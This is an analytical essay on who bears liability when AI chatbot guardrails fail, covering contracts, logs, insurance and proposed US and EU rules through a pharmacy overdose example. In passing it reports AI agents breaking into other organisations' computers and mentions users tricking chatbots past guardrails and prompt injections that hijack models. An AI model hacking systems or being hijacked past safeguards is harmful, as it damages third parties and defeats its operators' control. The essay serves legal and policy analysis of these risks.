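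The Directive permits waivers for small firms, but it isn't clear whether large vendors can use them too, and courts will have to decide. The better reading is probably that the Directive guarantees the waiver for small firms and leaves other agreements to national law. However, one could argue that legislators wouldn't have bothered to permit waivers for small firms if everyone could use them.

If a component's manufacturer is outside the EU, the Directive says its importer or authorised representative can be liable too, which makes it easier for the customer to find somebody to sue. She has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the identity of the company responsible. This period may therefore start later for a hidden filter vendor than for the pharmacy.

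A correction in May 2026 moved the start date by a day, so the new rules cover products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Member states must first write them into national law, and many are late. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026) found in September that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others had drafts, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. A directive doesn't normally create duties between private parties by itself, so a customer in a late country may have to rely on the older rules for a while.

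National versions of the Directive may also differ. One of its presumptions in favour of claimants applies only when they face "excessive difficulties" in proving their case. Lanphear and colleagues report that Finland and Sweden have proposed leaving out the word "excessive", and they expect claimants to sue in the most favourable country. They also question whether the Directive allows this change. Although they write as defence lawyers, their doubt seems reasonable because the Directive generally forbids national rules that are stricter or more lenient than its own.

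### What routers and filter vendors put in their contracts

The 5,000 cap in the worked case is typical of real contracts. OpenRouter's standard terms cap its total liability to a customer at $100 or the amount the customer paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. The cap covers claims "in contract, tort, or otherwise", so it would probably apply to a pharmacy seeking contribution.

The same terms disclaim any warranty that the output is suitable for medical or customer-facing use, and the pharmacy's chatbot involves both. They make the customer solely responsible for choosing models and adding human review and safeguards. They also contain an indemnity, a promise to cover another company's losses or legal claims. The customer must pay for claims connected with its use of the service, including "any dispute or issue between you and any third party".

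Larger customers get somewhat better terms. OpenRouter's *Enterprise Access Agreement* (2026) promises that the service will work as its documentation describes. If it doesn't, the customer is entitled to a repair or, failing that, to end the contract and get a partial refund. The agreement generally caps each side's liability at 12 months' payments, but this cap doesn't cover either side's indemnity. OpenRouter's liability for indemnities and breaches of confidentiality has a separate cap of $500,000, while the customer's indemnity has no cap.

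The two indemnities also cover different claims. The router's operator covers claims that its service infringes someone's intellectual property, but not claims that a model's output does. The customer covers claims arising from inputs, outputs and anything it does in reliance on an output. The pharmacy, as the customer, therefore covers claims arising from the overdose in event A.

Cloud companies use similar terms. AWS's customer agreement (2026), which applies to its services generally, provides them "as is" and caps each side's liability at 12 months' payments for the service involved. The customer must cover claims about its users' use of the services and disputes between it and those users. If such a claim leads to a subpoena, the customer also pays AWS's current hourly rates for the time its employees spend answering it.

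Small filter vendors openly limit their liability for filter failures. Under its terms, SafePrompt, which screens for prompt injections (hidden instructions meant to hijack a model), caps its liability at 12 months' payments or $100, even if an attack gets through. SovereignShield doesn't guarantee that it will catch every attack, and it excludes liability for indirect losses from a security breach even when the harmful message passed through its filter.

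A decent argument for such limits is that a vendor charging 5,000 a year can't cover the hospital bills of all its customers' customers without charging much more. But the limits also mean that a vendor selling protection from rare, expensive failures pays very little when one happens.

Some indemnities move losses the other way, towards the company that supplied the model. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) extend its indemnity for business customers to claims that a model's output infringes intellectual property, with exceptions. AWS makes a similar promise for its own models, without a damages cap, but withdraws it if the customer interferes with the available filters or fails to turn them on. A pharmacy that switched off a filter to reduce wrongful blocks could therefore lose protection against copyright claims. Neither promise about infringement would cover an overdose. AWS also states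 that its AI services aren't meant to be used by themselves for clinical decisions, and makes the customer responsible for any liability from such use.

Evidence about the wider market is limited. Jones Walker's *AI Vendor Liability Squeeze* (2025) cites an unnamed study in which 88 percent of AI vendors capped their own liability and only 17 percent guaranteed that they complied with regulations. The law firm calls the result a squeeze on customers, who are held responsible for systems they can't fully inspect.

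An indemnity can shift more of the loss than a cap. Suppose the router's operator is solvent and the law uses several liability, so the pharmacy owes 40,000. If the pharmacy had promised to indemnify both the router's operator and the filter vendor, it would also have to reimburse the 20,000 the operator owes and the 30,000 the vendor owes. It would bear 90,000 in total, even though the court found it 40 percent responsible.

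Courts may not enforce these clauses in full. New York law, which governs both OpenRouter contracts, requires clear wording for an indemnity to cover a company's own negligence. In *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992), New York's highest court held that a company monitoring fire alarms couldn't use a contractual limit to escape liability for gross negligence. A filter vendor that ignored repeated reports of missed overdoses could face the same argument.

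Contracts between companies don't stop outsiders from suing, either. Jones Walker describes *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a federal judge let a rejected job applicant sue the maker of screening software directly, on the theory that it acted as the employers' agent. The case concerns discrimination law and is only an analogy for injuries, but the software maker couldn't use a contract with an employer to end the applicant's suit.

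### Who holds the logs

To assign shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, a court needs to know what each company did. The relevant records include the exact answer, the name of the model, the router's settings, and the filter's score, version and threshold. These records may be spread across four companies' servers, and some may already have been deleted. If a model provider keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days and the customer's lawyer writes two months later, the logs will be gone.

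The pharmacy can decide to keep more, but OpenRouter's rights to the text depend on the setting it chooses. An enterprise customer that turns on logging grants OpenRouter a permanent licence to use the text and to sell it in anonymised form. Under the standard terms, OpenRouter also offers private storage, which saves a customer's text for later review under a licence the customer can revoke. A pharmacy should clearly prefer private storage for questions about medicines. It would still need a lawful reason to keep the questions and a date for deleting them.

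When a court orders disclosure under the Directive, it can make the defendant compile existing data into a new document and present it clearly. The court must keep the disclosure proportionate and protect trade secrets. For example, the vendor might have to produce a readable table of its filter's scores for dosing questions, but not the filter's source code. The pharmacy can also ask for evidence, such as the customer's screenshots.

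The Directive leaves disclosure by companies outside the lawsuit to national law. If the customer sues only the pharmacy, the Directive doesn't entitle her to the vendor's logs, so she has a reason to sue the vendor too, even though the pharmacy could pay for the whole loss.

A company can't disclose a log that never existed, but if the law required the product to keep one, the court can presume the product was defective. The EU AI Act will require automatic logging for high-risk systems, and companies will generally have to keep those logs for at least six months. The pharmacy's ordinary chatbot probably isn't high-risk, so the customer is unlikely to benefit from that presumption.

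American courts have broad powers to order disclosure, and parties can subpoena companies that aren't defendants. In the copyright litigation over ChatGPT, a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI in May 2025 to preserve conversations it would otherwise have deleted. That order later ended, but the court also required the company to hand over 20 million anonymised conversations. Such orders help only with data that still exists. If a company destroys electronic records after it should have expected a lawsuit, a federal court can tell the jury to assume the records were unfavourable to the company only if it meant to deprive the other side of them. Companies usually face no penalty for deleting logs on an ordinary schedule before anyone complained.

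### What insurers cover and exclude

The worked case assumed that the router's operator had no insurance. If the operator had a standard liability policy that covered the claim, the insurer would normally still have to pay despite the operator's insolvency. The customer could then collect the missing 20,000 under several liability, and the pharmacy could recover it under joint and several liability.

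The policy may not cover the claim. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and a group of wrongs that includes defamation, so it could affect events A and C. A narrower version excludes only that group of wrongs and would leave the overdose covered. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to offer their own AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use them at that time.

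Other types of policy may leave gaps too. Jones Walker warns that discrimination claims over AI don't fit neatly into cyber, professional or general liability insurance. Claims over an overdose have a similar problem, because cyber policies mainly cover security failures and professional policies often exclude bodily injury. Many policies also exclude liability that a company has only because it agreed to cover someone else's, so a pharmacy that agreed to indemnify its router's operator might have to pay the operator's share of the loss itself.

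Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that covers legal claims when an AI system performs worse than it did when the insurer assessed it. An example given at the launch was a chatbot whose accuracy fell from 95 to 85 percent. Such a policy may not help much in event A. If the insurer had accepted a filter that missed 5 percent of dangerous answers, and the answer that led to the overdose was among that 5 percent, the filter performed as expected.

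Shared filters worry insurers because one fault can cause losses at many companies at once, just as a second safeguard helps less when it misses the same errors as the first. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that the industry could absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not thousands of simultaneous losses caused by one AI provider's mistake. If 10,000 pharmacies use the same filter and an update stops it from reading decimal points, an insurer that covers many of them could receive all their claims in the same week.

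## Proposed rules for allocating responsibility

Contracts, insolvency and gaps in insurance now largely determine who bears the loss in a case like event A. Legislators and scholars have proposed rules that would settle more of this in advance. Some would protect companies from liability, either outright or in exchange for duties. Others would assign responsibility by a company's position in the chain, make most companies liable, or impose duties like those of online platforms. The proposals hardly mention guardrail companies, so how they would apply to the pharmacy's filter, router and monitor mostly has to be inferred.

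### Broad protection

On 20 March 2026 the White House published the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, a list of recommendations for Congress. One is that states shouldn't hold AI developers liable for "third parties' unlawful use of their models". The White House wants a single national standard because it thinks conflicting state laws would make American companies less competitive. The recommendation also fits the older principle that the seller of a lawful product isn't usually liable for crimes a buyer commits with it.

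This protection would do little in the pharmacy example. Nobody used the model unlawfully in event A, where the customer asked an ordinary question and got a wrong answer, or in event B. In event C, the model provider could argue that the pharmacy was the third party and used the model unlawfully by publishing the accusation. But the filter vendor didn't develop that model, so the recommendation wouldn't obviously protect the vendor. If the provider's argument succeeded, the rival would have one fewer company to sue and more reason to sue the vendor.

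Tran (2026), in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, objects that a chatbot's design is hard to separate from what the user typed, because its answer depends on both. A developer could therefore argue that a state safety rule penalises it for its users' behaviour. Tran expects a narrow rule, such as California's suicide protocol, to survive that argument. Broader duties to keep monitoring a system, or to adapt its safeguards as users change, would be easier to attack. This matters most to monitoring vendors, because those duties would create demand for their services.

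A defender of the framework could reply that states would write clearer rules in response, which Tran accepts is possible. A vendor would find it easier to obey a duty to check every dose against the leaflet than a duty to watch for emerging harms, but the leaflet rule wouldn't address a danger that legislators hadn't thought of.

Jess Miers, a law professor at the University of Akron, wants a new immunity for generative AI. Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* reports her view that Section 230 doesn't protect model providers, because chatbots' answers reflect their developers' editorial choices and the providers are at least partly the authors. But users also shape the answers, and some work hard to get forbidden ones. Miers finds it hard to justify liability when a company has reasonable safeguards and a user deliberately gets around them.

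Eugene Volokh, another law professor, has warned that giving AI companies Section 230 immunity for libel would leave the injured person with no claim against anyone. An immunity limited to cases where someone deliberately circumvents the guardrails would avoid most of that problem. It also wouldn't apply to any of the pharmacy's three events, since nobody tried to trick the chatbot.

Miers discusses developers' safeguards, not the separate companies that sell safeguards. Her idea would be awkward to extend to vendors such as SafePrompt, whose product is meant to catch people who try to get around a model's instructions. If a successful trick excused the vendor, the immunity would cover the failure its customers pay it to prevent. There is a much stronger case for excusing the customer that bought the filter.

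### Protection in exchange for duties

In Verfassungsblog, Bassini and Palumbo propose a "stick-and-carrot" approach. It would impose the DSA's duties on companies, including risk assessments, transparency and special treatment for reports from "trusted flaggers", organisations with recognised expertise in illegal content. It would also give companies a host's exemption from liability, which they would keep if they act on valid notices.

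Bassini and Palumbo's main premise is that safeguards inside a model aren't enough. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply before another company builds the model into a product, but some risks depend on that product. If a chatbot might encourage self-harm, for instance, the company running it may also need to warn the user, interrupt the conversation or contact emergency services. Bassini and Palumbo mention output filtering as a safeguard against deepfakes but don't discuss firms that sell filters.

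Bassini and Palumbo concede that an AI answer is hard to describe as third-party content. A more practical objection is that the rival in event C might get no compensation for the first false accusation, a gap the Munich court refused to create. They reply that their bargain avoids strict liability for the output of a "black box", and that small companies would benefit most. That is a fair point about a claim nobody could have predicted, but it is less convincing if the company could have checked the claim against its sources before showing it to anyone.

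The bargain fits event A badly. A notice comes too late for a customer who has already taken the tablets, and a wrong dose usually isn't illegal content, so the exemption may not cover it. In event B, however, treating chatbots like hosts could require the pharmacy to give the customer specific reasons for the refusal.

In the U.S. Senate, the RISE Act would give AI developers a safe harbour from liability for errors that arise when a "learned professional", such as a doctor, uses AI to serve a client. In return, developers would have to publish information about their models. The protection wouldn't cover fraud, knowing misrepresentation or use outside professional services. The safe harbour makes some sense when a pharmacist checks a dose with an AI tool, because the pharmacist may notice the mistake. The customer in event A used the chatbot herself, so the bill wouldn't protect anyone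 from her claim.

Another draft, the Great American AI Act of June 2026, would make large developers of the most advanced models report safety incidents and submit to third-party audits, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Trahan. It would also override state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) explains. In exchange for the audits, developers would gain some freedom from state rules rather than immunity in court. The audits wouldn't apply to an ordinary filter vendor.

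Legislators could create a safe harbour that exempts filter vendors from liability if their filters pass an independent test. Its effect would depend on what the test measures. Suppose a filter catches 90 percent of dangerous answers and wrongly blocks 3 percent of harmless ones. At a lower threshold, it catches 97 percent but wrongly blocks 12 percent. If the test requires a catch rate of 95 percent and ignores wrongful blocks, the vendor will lower the threshold. Among 100,000 answers, 100 of them dangerous, the filter would then catch 7 more dangerous ones and block about 9,000 more harmless ones.

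A test that limited both errors would prevent this. Vendors could still tune their filters to the test, so testers would need to keep changing the questions. Even then, a vendor that passed would have little legal reason to improve.

### Responsibility by position in the chain

*AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025), in the Journal of Tort Law, starts from the rules for suppliers of raw materials and components. It proposes five factors for courts to consider: the companies' relative expertise, the stage at which safety measures would be most efficient, the context in which the system operates, whether a supplier should have foreseen the particular use and risk, and how much each company participated in the harmful outcome. Its example of a supplier is a company that sells labelled data. The argument could easily extend to filter vendors, since a filter built into a chatbot is also a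 component.

In event A, the factors point to different parties. The filter vendor knows more about detecting harm, while the pharmacy knows more about medicines. A check is probably most efficient just before the customer sees the answer. A vendor that advertises to pharmacies should foresee questions about doses, but one that sells the same filter to every kind of business has a better excuse for missing them. Participation counts most against the model provider, since its model produced the wrong number.

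A court could reasonably use these factors to divide a loss in many different ways, which makes it hard for companies to set prices or buy insurance. A supporter could reply that judges already weigh similar factors for component suppliers, and that their decisions become more predictable as cases accumulate. But there is no body of cases about guardrail companies yet, so vendors have little of that predictability for now.

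Mozilla's *Civil Liability Along the AI Value Chain* presents a more structured version by Beatriz Botero Arcila, a law professor at Sciences Po in Paris. She would first choose between fault-based and strict liability, then decide how companies share it, and finally address the claimant's lack of information. She starts with shared liability for companies at fault, and would give claimants better access to evidence and ease or reverse their burden of proof. In some cases, she would apply strict liability instead. Like the Journal of Tort Law article, her proposal covers the whole chain and doesn't single out guardrails.

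Reversing the burden of proof would help the hospitalised customer a lot. The filter vendor would have to show that it had tested its filter properly, so she wouldn't have to guess what went wrong inside software she had never heard of. A careful vendor could still lose because its records were poor. Botero Arcila answers that companies respond to such rules by taking more care, and that they have better access to the evidence than the people they injure. A small vendor could reduce the risk of losing for lack of records by keeping its test results, which costs much less than keeping every message.

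In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have eased the burden of proof in fault-based claims, but it later withdrew the proposal. The new Product Liability Directive gives injured people some of the same help, but the rival shop would still have to rely on one of the EU's 27 national legal systems.

### Broad liability

On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act after several incidents in which AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers. According to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), the bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, to impose civil and criminal liability. Operators would be liable if they knew their agents would recklessly cause damage by hacking. Developers would be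 liable if they lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that their agents could hack.

Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, writes that the senators have introduced the bill, while LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, describes only plans to do so. The bill wouldn't apply to the pharmacy's three events, because none of them involves hacking. The reported provisions don't mention guardrail companies, although a developer might buy a filter to show that it had reasonable safeguards.

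Existing hacking law requires prosecutors to prove that the defendant knew the access was unauthorised. In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), a former Justice Department official doubts that this requirement works when an agent acts without instructions. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer, replies that a company can't keep claiming ignorance after several such incidents. The bill's "should have known" test would reduce this problem in cases against developers. Some Republicans worry about falling behind China, according to *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (Roll Call, 2026).

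Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in the U.S. Senate in September 2025. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, the sponsors expect the threat of liability to make developers design safer products, and they don't want to tell companies how to build AI.

The bill doesn't mention guardrails, but its definition of an AI system covers almost any software that uses an algorithm to make or support predictions or decisions. That includes the pharmacy's filter and router, and a monitor that scores answers. Anyone who designs, codes or owns such software counts as a developer. The customer in event A could therefore sue the filter vendor for careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken promise about the filter. She could also claim that the filter was unreasonably dangerous, in which case the vendor would be liable even if it had taken all possible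 care.

A court could infer that a product was defective, without direct proof, if the incident was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause. That rule suits an exploding battery better than a filter, because even good filters regularly miss things they are meant to catch.

The pharmacy would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the software or intentionally misused it. Changes that only reduce risk wouldn't count, so adding another filter wouldn't make it liable under this rule. But if a developer were insolvent or out of the court's reach, the pharmacy could be liable in its place.

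The bill would also stop developers from unreasonably limiting their own liability in contracts with deployers. In the earlier example of a 100,000 loss, the filter vendor's contract capped its contribution at 5,000, and the pharmacy bore 85,000. If a court struck down that cap and nothing else changed, the vendor would contribute its full 30,000 and the pharmacy would bear 60,000.

The bill's drafting creates a problem in Event C. The bill covers financial and reputational harm, and its headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer", but the section on lawsuits lists only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals as plaintiffs. The sole owner of a rival shop might be able to sue as an individual, but a rival company probably couldn't. The bill also leaves Section 230 unchanged, so a vendor accused of missing a libel could still argue that the claim treats it as a publisher.

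Critics can object that broad liability would make vendors block too much or leave the market. Reason's article similarly predicts that some companies, especially smaller ones, would find the legal risks too great if Congress flatly denied generative AI Section 230 protection. Supporters of the bill could answer that a careless-design claim normally requires a reasonable alternative design, and a filter that blocks half of all harmless questions wouldn't qualify. The woman in event B could also sue if she guessed her dose and was injured, unless the vendor's immunity for blocking defeated her claim. But most people whose questions a filter blocks suffer no injury they can prove, so the vendor would still face more legal risk from misses than from wrongful blocks.

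Other drafts take a similar approach. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes a bill that would give developers and deployers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the Great American AI Act, released a draft in October 2026 that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Senate negotiators also discussed combining a duty of care with limits on state laws, but their talks had stalled by late September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

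### Duties borrowed from online platforms

Gorwa and Veale study companies that host other people's models. One of their examples is GPT-4chan, which a researcher trained on over 130 million posts from an internet forum known for hate speech and then uploaded to Hugging Face. A chatbot using the model posted more than 30,000 messages on the forum. Hugging Face's chief executive first suggested keeping the model online with stronger warnings but removing the browser demo and the one-click deployment tool. The company eventually blocked all access.

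The episode shows that an intermediary has options between doing nothing and removing something. Gorwa and Veale also discuss licences that restrict how people use a model, controls on who can download it, automated moderation and open development of a site's policies. They think regulators could act through these companies, provided the companies are careful, fair and proportionate.

They don't discuss filter vendors, routers or monitors. Of these, the router is the closest match, since it also gives customers access to many companies' models. Its operator could refuse to send medical questions to a model that hasn't been tested on them, or send them only if the customer expressly asks. A filter vendor could accept reports from outsiders, such as the rival shop, and publish its rules for handling them.

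One Hugging Face user objected to the GPT-4chan decision because "a model is a tool" with good and bad uses. An intermediary can't foresee them all, and making it decide which ones to permit gives a private company a lot of power. Gorwa and Veale agree that models are tools, but say some can do more damage than a single harmful post. They also accept that current practices are limited and many safety systems are quite flawed. Partial restrictions seem a reasonable response to that uncertainty because the company can reverse them, though these restrictions wouldn't compensate the customer in event A.

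A June 2026 proposal from the Office of Sen. Warner (2026) would give AI agents that shop, bank or book travel for people a duty of loyalty to their users. The proposal doesn't address guardrails, and extending it to them would be difficult. In event B, for example, the filter served the pharmacy, whose interest in avoiding complaints may conflict with the customer's interest in getting an answer.

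### The three events compared

The table applies each approach to the filter vendor, even where its supporters had only model companies in mind. It assumes the pharmacy is still liable for its own carelessness. The last column compares the filter's threshold with that of a vendor that pays for some careless misses and almost no wrongful blocks. A filter with a higher threshold blocks less.

| Approach | A: who pays for the overdose | B: who pays for the wrongful block | C: who pays for the accusation | Who must act | Threshold |
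|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad protection | The pharmacy, if careless | Nobody | The pharmacy, if liable | Nobody new | Higher |
| DSA duties and exemption | Any careless company, if the exemption doesn't apply | Nobody, but the customer may get reasons | A company that ignores a valid notice | The pharmacy and vendor, after a notice | Higher, but lower for reported claims |
| Tested safe harbour | The pharmacy, or a vendor that failed the test | Usually nobody | The pharmacy, or a vendor that failed the test | The vendor, before selling the filter | Wherever the filter passes the test |
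| Position in the chain | Companies at fault, in shares | A careless vendor, if the block led to injury | Companies at fault, where the law allows the claim | The company best placed to add a check | Similar, or lower if the vendor must prove its care |
| AI LEAD Act | The vendor and model provider, or the pharmacy if they can't pay | The vendor, if the block led to injury | The vendor, if an individual can sue | Every developer | Lower |
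| Platform duties | Nobody, under these duties alone | Nobody, under these duties alone | Nobody, under these duties alone | The router's operator and the vendor | Similar, except after reports |

Only a test that limits wrongful blocks gives the vendor a strong reason to care about the many customers who are refused an answer but not injured. Suing over a refusal would usually cost far more than the claim is worth, so even a generous right to compensation wouldn't change the vendor's threshold much.

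### Filters, routers and monitors need different duties

A single rule requiring operators to stop harmful answers would suit a proxy filter, which can block an answer before the customer reads it. It wouldn't suit a router, which chooses a model before the answer exists, and a monitor's operator couldn't comply at all, because the monitor receives its copy after the answer is delivered. A rule requiring operators to act on what they know would have the opposite problem, because the monitor's operator may know the most, while the operator of a router that keeps no text may know almost nothing.

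A filter's vendor should test for the harms it says the filter catches, measure how often the filter misses harmful content and how often it flags harmless content, and tell customers about known gaps. If the vendor supplies only a score, the customer, such as a pharmacy, should be responsible for acting on it.

A router's operator should be responsible for how the router chooses between models. Suppose the pharmacy's customers send 20,000 questions a month, 1,000 of them about doses. The cheap model costs $0.001 per question and gets 2 percent of doses wrong, while a better one costs $0.01 and gets 0.2 percent wrong. Sending only the dosing questions to the better model, instead of sending everything to the cheap one, raises the monthly cost from $20 to $29 and reduces the number of wrong doses from 20 to two. The operator can make that change without reading any answers, but it needs to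 know how each model performs on medical questions. If the pharmacy has seen those figures and still insisted on the cheap model, it should bear most of the responsibility.

A monitoring vendor should have to send useful alerts promptly to somebody who can act on them. If the cheap model gives ten customers a day the wrong dose, an alert can't protect the first customer, but 60 others avoid a wrong answer if the pharmacy switches models after one day instead of seven. A vendor that carelessly delays an alert should therefore be liable to the later customers but not to the first. A vendor shouldn't have to report problems in text that its privacy settings hide from it.

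Because of these differences, a vendor could turn its blocking filter into one that only flags messages, then claim the lighter duties of a monitor. The law could discourage this by basing the vendor's duties on what it was able to do and what it had promised the pharmacy, regardless of the product's name. The same test would work for a company such as OpenRouter, which, for a single question, can choose a model, block the prompt and copy the exchange to a monitoring service.

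A general duty of reasonable care could still cover all three layers, because what counts as reasonable already depends on the task. It would be simpler than three separate statutes and easier to apply to future products. But vendors need more specific guidance to comply before anyone gets hurt, and the specific requirements for one layer would be useless or impossible to meet in another.
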